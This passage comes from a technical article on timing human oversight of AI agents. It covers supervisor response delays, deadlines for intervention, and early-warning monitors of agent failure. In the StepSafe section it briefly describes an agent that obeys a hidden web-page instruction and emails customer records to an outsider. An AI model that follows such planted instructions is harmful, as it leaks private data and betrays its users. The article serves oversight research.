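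Those review times are a reasonable low estimate of how long someone needs to read a request and form a view, since an agent's run usually leaves more to read than a single response. If the review times in the slower group follow the lognormal curve used above for drivers, the median is about 65 seconds and one person in twenty needs more than 3 minutes 13 seconds.

A shorter review isn't always better. People in that experiment spent about as long on responses that broke their stated constraints as on responses that met them. An organisation that measures only speed could therefore think reviewers had understood a response quickly when they had approved it hastily.

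### Operators of remote vehicles

A remote operator who helps automated vehicles faces the same delays, plus the time it takes to connect. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) derives the usual steps from interviews with experts. The vehicle notifies the operator while it carries out a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, such as coming to a stop. The operator then connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. Once the vehicle is in a safe state, the operator takes over and chooses whether to drive it remotely or only assist its automation.

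The operator therefore usually takes over a vehicle that is standing still, and has time to connect and look around. The delay is still a problem if the vehicle is blocking a lane or junction. If the vehicle can't reach a safe state by itself, the operator has to connect and understand the scene before the hazard arrives, which takes longer than the few seconds a driver in the seat needs.

### One supervisor with many agents

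The number of agents people run at once varies widely. Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed typically ran three. Johnston and colleagues looked at Codex users in the week before June 11, 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, whereas 28.6% of OpenAI staff had five or more at some point.

The number matters because all the agents share one person's time. Suppose, in another invented example, that each agent asks one question an hour at a random moment. The supervisor needs six minutes on average to deal with a question, including rebuilding and deciding, and takes the questions in order. With *n* agents, the supervisor is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *n*/10 of the time. The standard formula for a single queue, which assumes that handling times vary randomly around the mean (following an exponential distribution),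 gives

average time from question to completed answer = 6 / (1 − *ρ*) minutes.

| Agents | Share of time busy | Average time to answer | 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 9 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |

With ten agents, the supervisor never catches up. The supervisor works at the same speed in every row, and only the waiting time changes. A 20-minute warning is early enough 95% of the time for a supervisor with one agent, but only 49% of the time with eight.

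The formula fits best when agents continue other work and may ask again before they get an answer. If each agent stops until someone replies, the queue cannot hold more questions than there are agents, and the longest waits are shorter. The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor does nothing else and never leaves.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out what each extra question costs. In their model, a language model answers incoming queries and can pass doubtful ones to a queue for human experts. In the simplest version, the experts finish one query per round with probability *μ*, so each takes 1/*μ* rounds on average. If *b* queries are waiting, all *b* wait for the first answer, *b* − 1 of them for the next one, and so on. When each waiting query costs *c* per round, clearing the queue costs on average

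*c* · (*b* + (*b* − 1) + … + 1) / *μ* = *c* · *b*(*b* + 1) / (2*μ*).

Total waiting time grows roughly with the square of the number of questions in the queue. If each answer takes ten minutes, four queued questions add up to 100 minutes of waiting and eight add up to 360. Each added question also delays any that arrive before the queue clears.

The best policy therefore compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of expert review, including the extra waiting it causes. It sends a query to an expert only if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold that depends on the current backlog. Saketos and colleagues tested this on 50,000 medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts could clear every question before the next round, but was essential for keeping costs low when they couldn't.

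The order in which a person answers agents also matters, and an agent can't work it out from its own task alone. Wang, Liu and Wang give an example with two tasks that are missing information. Task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the information in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't find what it needs there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should instead answer B first and let A's agent search, because a successful search leaves the person free for the third task.

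Their model also shows how an agent can keep working during some of the delay. An agent with other useful work can ask at once and carry on while it waits, but one with nothing left to do may do better to search the records first. In simulations with 48 tasks, a policy that accounted for how questions delay one another cost 59% less than one that always asked. The simulated person always answered correctly and appeared at random, so the figure shows the value of coordination under those assumptions, not the saving an organisation can expect.

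### Measuring the delay in one's own organisation

Many organisations have had little reason to measure how long their supervisors take to respond. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that only five needed to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some systems collected requests into hourly or overnight batches. An organisation that wants agents to hand off before a deadline needs to measure its own supervisors' response times, because these depend on its working hours, its tools and the number of agents per person.

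Four timestamps for each request are enough to start with: when the agent sent it, when a person first opened it, when that person first acted on it and when they resolved the problem.

| Interval | What it mostly contains |
|---|---|
| Request to first view | Noticing and queueing |
| First view to first action | Rebuilding and deciding |
| First action to resolution | Repair |

A delivered notification doesn't count as a view, since the message can sit on a locked phone. Supervisors also sometimes open a request and set it aside to finish another, which adds queueing time to the second row. Logging how many requests were open at each moment, and which one the supervisor was working on, makes it possible to separate out that queueing time. Automatic approvals don't belong in the data.

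Like the drivers who never respond, unanswered requests stay in the data. They are recorded with the time until the log ended or the agent withdrew the question. If 7% of night-time requests are still open after eight hours, the 95th percentile of night-time response times is more than eight hours.

The organisation should then report the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of the total time, by hour of the day and by type of request. The five most common reasons Claude stopped would make a reasonable first list of types. Supplying a password may take seconds once someone sees the request, while choosing between two designs may take an afternoon.

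Dividing requests by hour of the day and into five types makes 120 groups. If each group needs 59 independent observations, as in the example with drivers, the organisation must collect 7,080 requests. Most organisations will do better with a few blocks of time, such as office hours, evenings, nights and weekends. Requests that arrive during the same long meeting are not independent observations, because they all wait for the same reason.

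The log should record how many agents each supervisor had running. In the example above, going from five agents to eight raises the 95th percentile from 36 minutes to 90. An organisation that adds agents therefore has to measure again before relying on the old lead time.

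## Finding the last moment at which help still works

To decide when the agent should give its warning, a designer needs to know the deadline as well as the 12 minutes a supervisor needs. The deadline in the database example was obvious because the deletion ran at minute 40, but most tasks have no scheduled moment of failure. An agent that misunderstands its instructions in the first minute may keep working for an hour, and it is hard to say how late someone could still have corrected the mistake.

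Researchers have looked for the deadline for help by identifying actions that nobody can undo, tracing failed runs back to the mistake that caused the failure, and giving help at different times to see when it stops working.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The deadline is easiest to find when the damage comes from a single action, such as a deletion, a payment or an email to an outsider. Help has to arrive before that action takes effect, so a designer can list such actions in advance and treat each one as a deadline.

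*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each harmful run in its recordings of language-model agents: the first step at which the risk was visible, the step that broke the rules, and the deadline, which is the last step at which stopping the agent would still have prevented the harm. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to leak customer records at step 3, copies the records to a folder it isn't allowed to use at step 6, and emails them to an outsider at step 9. The copying breaks the rules, but the deadline is step 9 because the records don't leave the company until the email is sent.

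A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, annotated the runs, so these deadlines are based largely on a reading of transcripts. The monitor that Gu and colleagues trained on them checks each action before it runs, so it could block the email as late as step 9. A person who needs several minutes to respond would have to be warned much sooner.

Whether an action is irreversible depends on the circumstances. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for robots, includes five ways of getting stuck: an object falls off the table, a motor burns out, an item lands where neither arm can reach it, loose particles scatter too far, or the robot performs steps in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it. The tape can be anything from easily peelable to permanent, so the same mistake may or may not be reversible. Similarly, deleting a database is irreversible only if there is no backup elsewhere.

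A list of irreversible actions also leaves out slow failures. An agent that writes a report from the wrong data may never take an irreversible action, but the report is still useless when it is due.

### Tracing a failure back to the decisive error

A *decisive error* is the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have turned the run into a success. The idea comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failures in groups of cooperating agents, and *CORRECT* (2025) states it formally. Let *R* be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let *τ*[*k*] be the failed run with step *k* replaced by a correct alternative. The steps whose correction would have rescued the run form the set

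*D* = {*k* : *R*(*τ*[*k*]) = 1},

and the decisive error is the smallest *k* in *D*.

Help that arrives by then leaves nothing to repair, but the last useful moment often comes later. If the migrating agent picks the wrong date format at minute 5 and copies every row with it, the decisive error is at minute 5, but a supervisor who cancels the deletion at minute 39 still saves the data. The largest *k* in *D* is a better estimate of the deadline because it is the last step where one correction would have rescued the run. Anyone who can correct steps and rerun them can find both the decisive error and the largest *k*.

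Annotators have mostly found decisive errors by reading through runs. Those working on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* followed guidelines to pick the agent most responsible and then its mistaken step, with some subjectivity allowed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a step counts as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Even under this rule, some runs succeed despite a marked error, and others fail without a single decisive one.

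Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also estimated when it became too late for an agent to recover. They studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked each run. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half the runs had reached what they call lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course. Visible signs of failure typically appeared only around step 16.

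The median gap between decisive error and lock-in was a single step, although the medians above suggest about five steps in which to help. The gap varied widely, with 39% of the errors leaving no step for recovery and 20% leaving more than ten. Planning for the typical run will therefore bring help too late for many failures and needlessly early for others.

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. A supervisor who checked at step 10 could presumably have told the agent to move its files. Lock-in means the agent didn't recover on its own, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove recovery was impossible. Lock-in is a cautious deadline for a handoff, because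 a person may still be able to help afterwards.

### Restarting agents partway through a failed run

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used experiments instead of judgement. They rebuilt the exact state of the agent's computer at many points in a failed run and let the agent continue from each point, over and over. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

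*V*(*t*) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it carries on from step *t*.

At the start of a run, *V* equals the agent's usual success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. Shen and colleagues call the step where *V* falls most the decisive step. They define the point of no return as the earliest step where they can be 95% confident that *V* is no more than 0.15, provided they can be equally confident of this at every later step. In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before that step and in none of 32 started after it.

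The measurements covered 47 failed software repairs by an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B and required 15,576 continuations. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for half of the loss in the agent's chance of success, which declined over many steps. For failures like these, the deadline for help depends on how small a chance of success the designer is willing to accept.

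The experiment also casts doubt on deadlines found by reading. Four language models acting as judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. That comparison is harsh, because even the researchers' full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. It is more worrying that *V* didn't fall at all at 64 of the 95 tested steps that the judges had labelled. *V* also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had labelled.

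*V* describes an agent that carries on alone, and other kinds of help can work for longer. The researchers calculated from the measured curves that abandoning the run at the point of no return and starting afresh would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.53. Restarting as soon as it was clearly worthwhile would raise it to 0.57. When they actually restarted the agent at those earlier points, 39% of 240 new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. A restart also has a deadline, because the new run must finish within the remaining steps. The last useful moment therefore depends on the kind of help, as *RESCUE* (2026) also found for robots.

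### Supplying missing information at different times

To find out how long a person's help stays useful, researchers can give the same help early in some runs and late in others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 84 task variants whose instructions lacked something important. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair). The missing piece was the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or background context.

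Agents worked with full instructions, with incomplete instructions alone, or with incomplete instructions and a message that supplied the missing piece at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run. The researchers set these points using the average length of runs with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether an agent noticed that something was missing. Up to four models each tried every condition three times, for over 6,000 runs in all. The score is the share of model-and-task pairs with at least one success in three attempts. The table omits the 15 pairs from TheAgentCompany with missing constraints, where every score was zero even with full instructions.

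| Missing information | Pairs | No help | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
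| TheAgentCompany: goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
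| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The effect is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task did almost as well as those with full instructions. At 30% most of the benefit had gone, and from 70% on the information made no difference. In one task the user wanted a CSV file and the agents assumed JSON. By the halfway point, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions and start again.

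With help on missing inputs, the result fell more slowly, from 0.46 at 10% to 0.36 at 30% and 50%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, for instance by searching a database until they find the right table. But the early benefit over no help was much smaller, at 0.13, and by 30% it had shrunk to 0.03, about a quarter of its early size. The benefit for goals had shrunk by nearly the same proportion, so this benchmark gives little evidence that information about inputs keeps its value longer.

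The researchers explain the decline with a bound on the value of late help. Let VOI(*t*), the value of information, be the gain in success from information that arrives at time *t*, and let *C*(*t*) be the share of the actions so far that depended on it. Then

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*)).

If a share *C* of the agent's actions depended on the missing goal, learning the goal now can bring at most 1 − *C* of the original benefit, so a *C* of 60% leaves at most 40%. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the full benefit was 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and the benefit at 30% was 0.10, so the bound holds there only if *C* was at most 75%. The study didn't measure *C*, so this explanation is untested. It also assumes that an agent can't undo what it has done, although converting a finished file to another format may take one step. And if an agent has taken only one action and it was wrong, *C* = 1, so the bound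 implies that help is worthless even though the agent has only one action to redo.

### Where the summary goes beyond the results

Of Gulati and colleagues' 22 results for clarification given 70 or 90% of the way through a run, twelve are above the result without help, four equal it and six are below it. This contradicts their abstract, which says that putting off any type of clarification past the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. All eight late results on SWE-Bench Pro are above the result without help, including clarification of constraints at 90%, which scored 0.68 against 0.56. The best evidence of harm is for clarification of inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, which scored 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of about two pairs out of 28. Designing agents to keep quiet in the second half of a task on this evidence would be a mistake.

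The abstract also says that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run. That is roughly true of MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% still scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 without help. On TheAgentCompany, the information didn't help at any point. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the message at 10% arrived at the first action, or at the second in the longest tasks, and the message at 30% arrived between the first and the sixth. The advice for short tasks is therefore to settle the goal before acting.

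Most of the groups are small. The goal curve on MCP-Atlas consists of 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 successes out of 18, and 9 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 71%. The pairs also aren't independent, because several models worked on the same few tasks. With five pairs in the context group, a single pair moves the score by 0.20. In significance tests, the researchers found a reliable benefit only for goals and constraints, only in tasks that fail without the missing information, and only up to 30% of the run. With so little data, the lack of a reliable benefit after that point doesn't show that later help is useless.

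They also argue that the best time to help depends on the task more than on the model, because different models' scores rise and fall together. But the agreement was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made hardly any difference, so the scores may have moved together simply because the models found the same tasks hard.

Even when late help works, the agent has already wasted work before getting it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of actions that had no counterpart in runs with full instructions rose from 0.7 when help came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

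### When agents chose the moment themselves

In a separate test of 300 unscripted sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. They warned the agents in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
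| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked | not reported |

The researchers conclude that no model asks within the best window for any type of information, though elsewhere in the paper they place GPT-5.2's average of 43% inside the window for inputs. Their conclusion about goals fits the MCP-Atlas curve, but the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the goal curve is flat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 while asking later and less often, so something other than timing probably explains the difference in success.

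These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask for help more often or earlier. But the agents that Chen and colleagues tested more recently were still slow to escalate, even when they had a tool for it.

### Stopping and correcting robots

Robots allow more exact tests, because researchers can replay the same movement and change only the moment of intervention. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed, with only friction holding the object in place. For each run in which the object fell, they looked for the latest moment when an emergency stop would have prevented the fall.

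The researchers used binary search to find the last moment at which stopping the arm still saved the object. They replayed the run and stopped the arm halfway between the start and the fall. If the object stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They continued until a stop at one time step saved the object and a stop at the next didn't. If a fall comes at 0.86 seconds and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the search covers about 26 frames and needs only about five replays. The researchers labelled 5,775 simulated runs and 254 runs on a real robot, where they had to reset the object and repeat the movement for each replay.

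The search assumes that if a stop at one moment works, every earlier stop would work too. That may not hold for an arm that speeds up and slows down, because an abrupt stop at high speed can throw the object off. On the real robot, small differences between replays could also shift the result.

With these labels, Shangguan and colleagues could score alarms against a tested deadline. On the real robot's data, one version of their monitor reached 94.4% precision and 98.5% recall, and raised the alarm on average 93% of the way to the deadline. They count alarms after the deadline as false positives, which lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged. The 98.5% therefore doesn't measure *on-time recall*, the share of all failing runs that get a warning early enough.

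An alarm just before the deadline is ideal for an automatic stop, since the robot loses as little time as possible. In one trial, the arm would have dropped its load 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. It slowed down as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. No person could have taken over in that time, so for this task the last useful moment to ask for human help is before the arm starts to move.

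*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler kind of help on a robot in simulated kitchens. A vision-language-action model controls the robot by turning images and instructions into movements. The model plans about five seconds of movement at a time and doesn't process new images until the robot has finished, so if a cup slips in the meantime, the robot carries on as though it still held the cup. CheckVLA compares the camera images with what the planned movements should produce, and when the two diverge it has the model rewrite the rest of the plan.

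The researchers disturbed the robot in various ways, such as by pushing an object. For each run that then failed without help, they defined the *irreversibility time* as the earliest time after which none of the repairs they tried could restore success. A warning is timely if it comes after the disturbance becomes visible and if

warning time + repair delay < irreversibility time.

This is the on-time condition with computing time in place of a person's takeover time. The computing delay was normally three control steps, or 0.3 seconds. With a threshold that caused false alarms in 4.8% of successful runs, CheckVLA warned in time in 77.9% of failing runs. These timely warnings typically left 1.3 seconds to spare after the delay.

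Most runs with a timely warning still failed if the robot got only one repair. A single rewrite rescued 16.9% of runs that would otherwise have failed. The irreversibility time shows how long any of the tested repairs could still work, but the one chosen at the moment of the alarm may not work. Repair was possible in 90.4% of lightly disturbed runs but only 42.1% of heavily disturbed ones, so in over half of the heavily disturbed runs there was no point at which this kind of help could work.

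The clearest result concerns delay. Liu and colleagues started repairs from the same alarms but varied how long the new plan took to arrive.

| Delay after the alarm | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% |
| 1 s | 31.4% |
| Ignore the alarm until the next regular plan | 34.0% |

After a one-second delay, intervening was slightly worse than ignoring the alarm. The robot had kept moving while the new plan was being prepared, and little of the old plan remained to change.

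### Counting back when help loses value gradually

The on-time condition treats the last useful moment as a cliff: help works before it and fails after it. For many tasks, a slope is more realistic. Let *v*(*t*) be the chance of success if help arrives at time *t*. If the agent asks at time *w* and keeps working, and the answer takes a varying time *T*, its chance of success is the average of

*v*(*w* + *T*).

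If half the answers arrive immediately and half arrive after another 40% of the run, an agent that asks 10% of the way through a run gets its answer at 10% or 50%. On the MCP-Atlas goal curve, its probability of success is then (0.78 + 0.44)/2 = 0.61. An agent that asks at 30% gets its answer at 30% or 70%, and its probability of success falls to about 0.45. A designer can compare warning times this way without choosing a single deadline.

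An agent can also make delay less harmful by changing the order of its work. While it waits, it can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, as in the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, so a late answer won't force it to redo that work.

To measure the slope for a system, a designer can rerun tasks with help arriving at different times. The reruns must use the kind of help supervisors will give in practice, because a restart, a correction and an emergency stop have different deadlines. Estimating each success rate to within about ten percentage points takes up to 96 independent runs, so testing five arrival times and a comparison without help takes up to 576.

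When a task can't be rerun, people can mark the deadline for help in a recording. *FLUID* (2026), which concerns systems that guide people through practical tasks, lets annotators use later events to decide when help would have become useless, but not to decide when the system had enough evidence to offer it. Using hindsight for the second decision would make the available lead time look longer than it was.

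## Choosing a signal that shows trouble early

In the database example, the warning has to arrive by minute 28, which is possible only if something observable has changed by then. A *monitor* is a model or rule that estimates, during a run, whether the run will fail. It can use only the *prefix*, the part of the run that has happened so far.

The earliest signals are limits a designer can look up before the run, such as the end of a mapped road. An agent's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes while producing an output, can change before it acts. Patterns in its actions can signal trouble only after it has done something unusual. An agent can state its confidence at any time, but these statements are often unreliable.

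### Limits known in advance

A car that is allowed to drive itself only on mapped motorways can calculate when it will reach the end of the map. It will certainly need a driver there, so a request to take over can't be a false alarm, and the car can send it early enough to give the driver the time they need.

The database example is harder because nobody knows in advance whether the copy is faulty, even though the time of the deletion is known. A designer can still schedule the search for faults. If the agent finishes comparing the old and new tables by minute 28, the supervisor has 12 minutes to deal with any problems before the deletion.

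Designers can also check at every step whether a tool's output looks the way it should. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a rule that flags any result in a form the tool could not have produced. The rule flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information, nearly always within one step. It misses corrupted results that have the right form.

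### Stated confidence and patterns in actions

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, compared several signals in 2,183 runs by web agents built on five models. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random partial run that has already gone wrong above a random one that hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover the models and two benchmarks.

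| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the agent states, averaged over the prefix | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| Agreement between repeated answers to the same question | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Patterns in the actions so far | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Probabilities the model gave its own words (four models) | 0.63 to 0.86 |

The action patterns are 31 simple counts and rates, such as how often the agent repeated an action, went in a loop or received an error. They require no extra queries and work as well as the word probabilities, which some companies don't reveal.

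These scores measure how well a signal detects trouble that has already begun, not whether it changes before the error. A run counts as having gone wrong from the first critical error that the agent never corrected. A language model picked that step after reading the whole run, and its choice was within one step of the human choice in 80% of the 150 runs checked.

Action patterns also miss some kinds of failure. Dubey trained a monitor on logs of healthy runs to raise an alarm when a run departs from them. On nine sets of runs, it caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of agents given the wrong document. An agent with the wrong document can still act normally. The monitor also had to be specific to the agent. After calibration on one model, it did no better than chance on another and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, though recalibration brought its AUROC back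 up to 0.885.

### How PrefixGuard learns from final outcomes

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor using only the logs of past runs and a record of which ones failed. They used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

PrefixGuard turns each step into a record with seven fields: background data, the agent's observation, its action, the tool, the tool's arguments, the result and the status. A language model works out where to find these fields in a benchmark's logs just once, before training, so the finished monitor runs without a language model. A program then converts the record into 4,096 numbers that reflect which words and word pairs stand out in it. From these, a small network estimates how likely the step is to belong to each of 16 event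 types, or 32 on TerminalBench. The network learns these types during training by grouping steps in whichever way best helps it predict failure.

A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step, then updates the risk. If *a*ₜ holds the event probabilities at step *t* and *h*ₜ is the summary, then

*h*ₜ = GRU(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), risk at step *t* = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*).

GRU is the type of recurrent network, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the summary includes the earlier steps, the same event can mean different things in different runs. For example, a first attempt at a repair may be harmless, but a fourth attempt at the same repair suggests that the agent is stuck.

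The training labels come from the final outcome and a *prediction horizon*, which is how far ahead the monitor should predict failure. For a run of *T* steps and a horizon of *H* steps, the label at step *t* is

1 if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

In one customer-service run, the agent tried to get picture messages working on a phone and gave up at step 20. With a horizon of three, steps 17 to 20 get the label 1 and the first 16 get 0. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 get the label 1, including a sensible diagnosis at the start that also appeared in a successful run of the same task. PrefixGuard raised the alarm at step 13, and the agent kept trying repairs without changing the phone's network mode. Under the three-step label, that alarm counts as an error because the run still had seven steps to go, but it would have been a useful warning for a supervisor.

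The same labelling would also work for a car that predicts its own *disengagements*, the moments when the automation gives up control or a safety driver takes over. An engineer could label the last ten seconds before each past disengagement as positive and train a monitor on the car's sensor readings. Ten seconds would cover the average time budget of 8.65 seconds in the takeover experiments. But all ten seconds get the same label, so a monitor could score well by recognising only the last two seconds, which would be too late for most drivers.

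Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to target false alarms in 10% of successful runs. Averaged over the horizons they tried, PrefixGuard warned before the end in 56.1% of failed runs on WebArena and 93.0% on τ²-Bench, with the other two benchmarks in between. They measure earliness by "lead", the share of a run's steps remaining at the first alarm. PrefixGuard's lead averaged 0.15 to 0.39 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for four simpler monitors. One of those monitors, a statistical test for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with only 4 to 8% of the run left.

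The averages hide a strong effect of the horizon:

| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Failures caught, *H* = 3 | Lead, *H* = 3 | Failures caught, no limit | Lead, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.3 | 51% | 0.04 | 66% | 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.5 | 100% | 0.17 | 88% | 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 32.4 | 74% | 0.06 | 70% | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 36.9 | 96% | 0.22 | 88% | 0.62 |

Longer horizons gave earlier warnings on every benchmark but caught fewer failures on three of the four. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a monitor could do well partly by recognising tasks that agents usually fail. This weakens the case for an unlimited horizon, which otherwise looks like a good trade-off. Huang and colleagues haven't measured how PrefixGuard performs on new tasks or new agents.

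### Why a share of a run is not a number of minutes

A designer can't tell from a lead of 0.39 whether a supervisor has time to help. In the picture-message run, the lead was (20 − 13)/20 = 0.35, or seven steps, which might take ten seconds or an hour.

Steps within a run also differ in length. Suppose the database migration has 20 steps and the monitor raises the alarm after step 14, so the lead is 0.30. If all steps took equally long, 12 of the 40 minutes would remain and the supervisor would have a 95% chance of saving the data. But if copying the tables took the first 39 minutes and the last six steps were checks of ten seconds each, only one minute would remain with the same lead.

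Multiplying the lead by the average run length doesn't give a reliable number of steps either. Huang and colleagues average the lead over all failed runs and count a missed failure as zero. On WebArena with a horizon of three, the lead was 0.035 and the monitor caught 51.4% of failures, so the average lead in the runs it caught was 0.035/0.514, or about 7%. Seven percent of the average 9.3 steps is 0.6 of a step, but an alarm counts only if it comes at least one full step before the end. The failed runs with a warning must therefore have been longer than average.

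Lead also measures the time until the run ends, rather than the time until a supervisor can no longer help. If an agent ruins its work at step 10 and then repeats itself until step 80, a monitor can raise the alarm long before the run ends but too late for the supervisor to help. Lead can also understate the time available, because a bad report may sit unsent long after the agent has finished it. To measure the real lead time, a designer has to log the clock time of every step and count from the alarm to the last moment when help would be useful.

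### Clear evidence often comes late

Even a perfect monitor can't detect a failure until the turns so far contain some sign of it. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in failed dialogues and agent runs. Three language models read each complete run and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. In the table, a turn is clearly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

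| Type of run | Clearly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Booking appointments | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuading people to donate | 9.0% | 59% |
| Agents using apps (AppWorld) | 11.3% | 63% |
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 9.5% | 69% |

If the 40-minute migration followed the pattern of the booking dialogues, the first clear sign of trouble would come after about 33 minutes. The supervisor would have less than seven minutes left, which is only slightly more than the median takeover time. If it followed the donation dialogues instead, about 16 minutes would remain. These are averages, so in many runs the first clear sign would come later.

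The raters knew how each run had ended, and their ratings don't establish what caused the failure. Human annotators checked 50 runs and found the same pattern, and their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the model ratings.

An agent can make a mistake well before any evidence of it appears. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible signs typically appeared only after lock-in, when the agent could no longer recover without outside help. A monitor that waits for clear evidence in runs like these will often warn after that point.

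A monitor can warn earlier if it acts on weaker evidence. In the TerminalBench failures it caught, PrefixGuard with an unlimited horizon raised its alarm on average about 30% of the way through the run. That is well before the average first clear sign in any of Baidya and colleagues' datasets, though the tasks are different. Such early alarms probably depend on small hints, such as a type of task that often goes wrong, so the supervisor may open the run and find nothing to correct. An alarm like this is a good reason to watch the run more closely or have a person do the task from the start, but it's of little use for a quick repair.

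### Learning which turns matter
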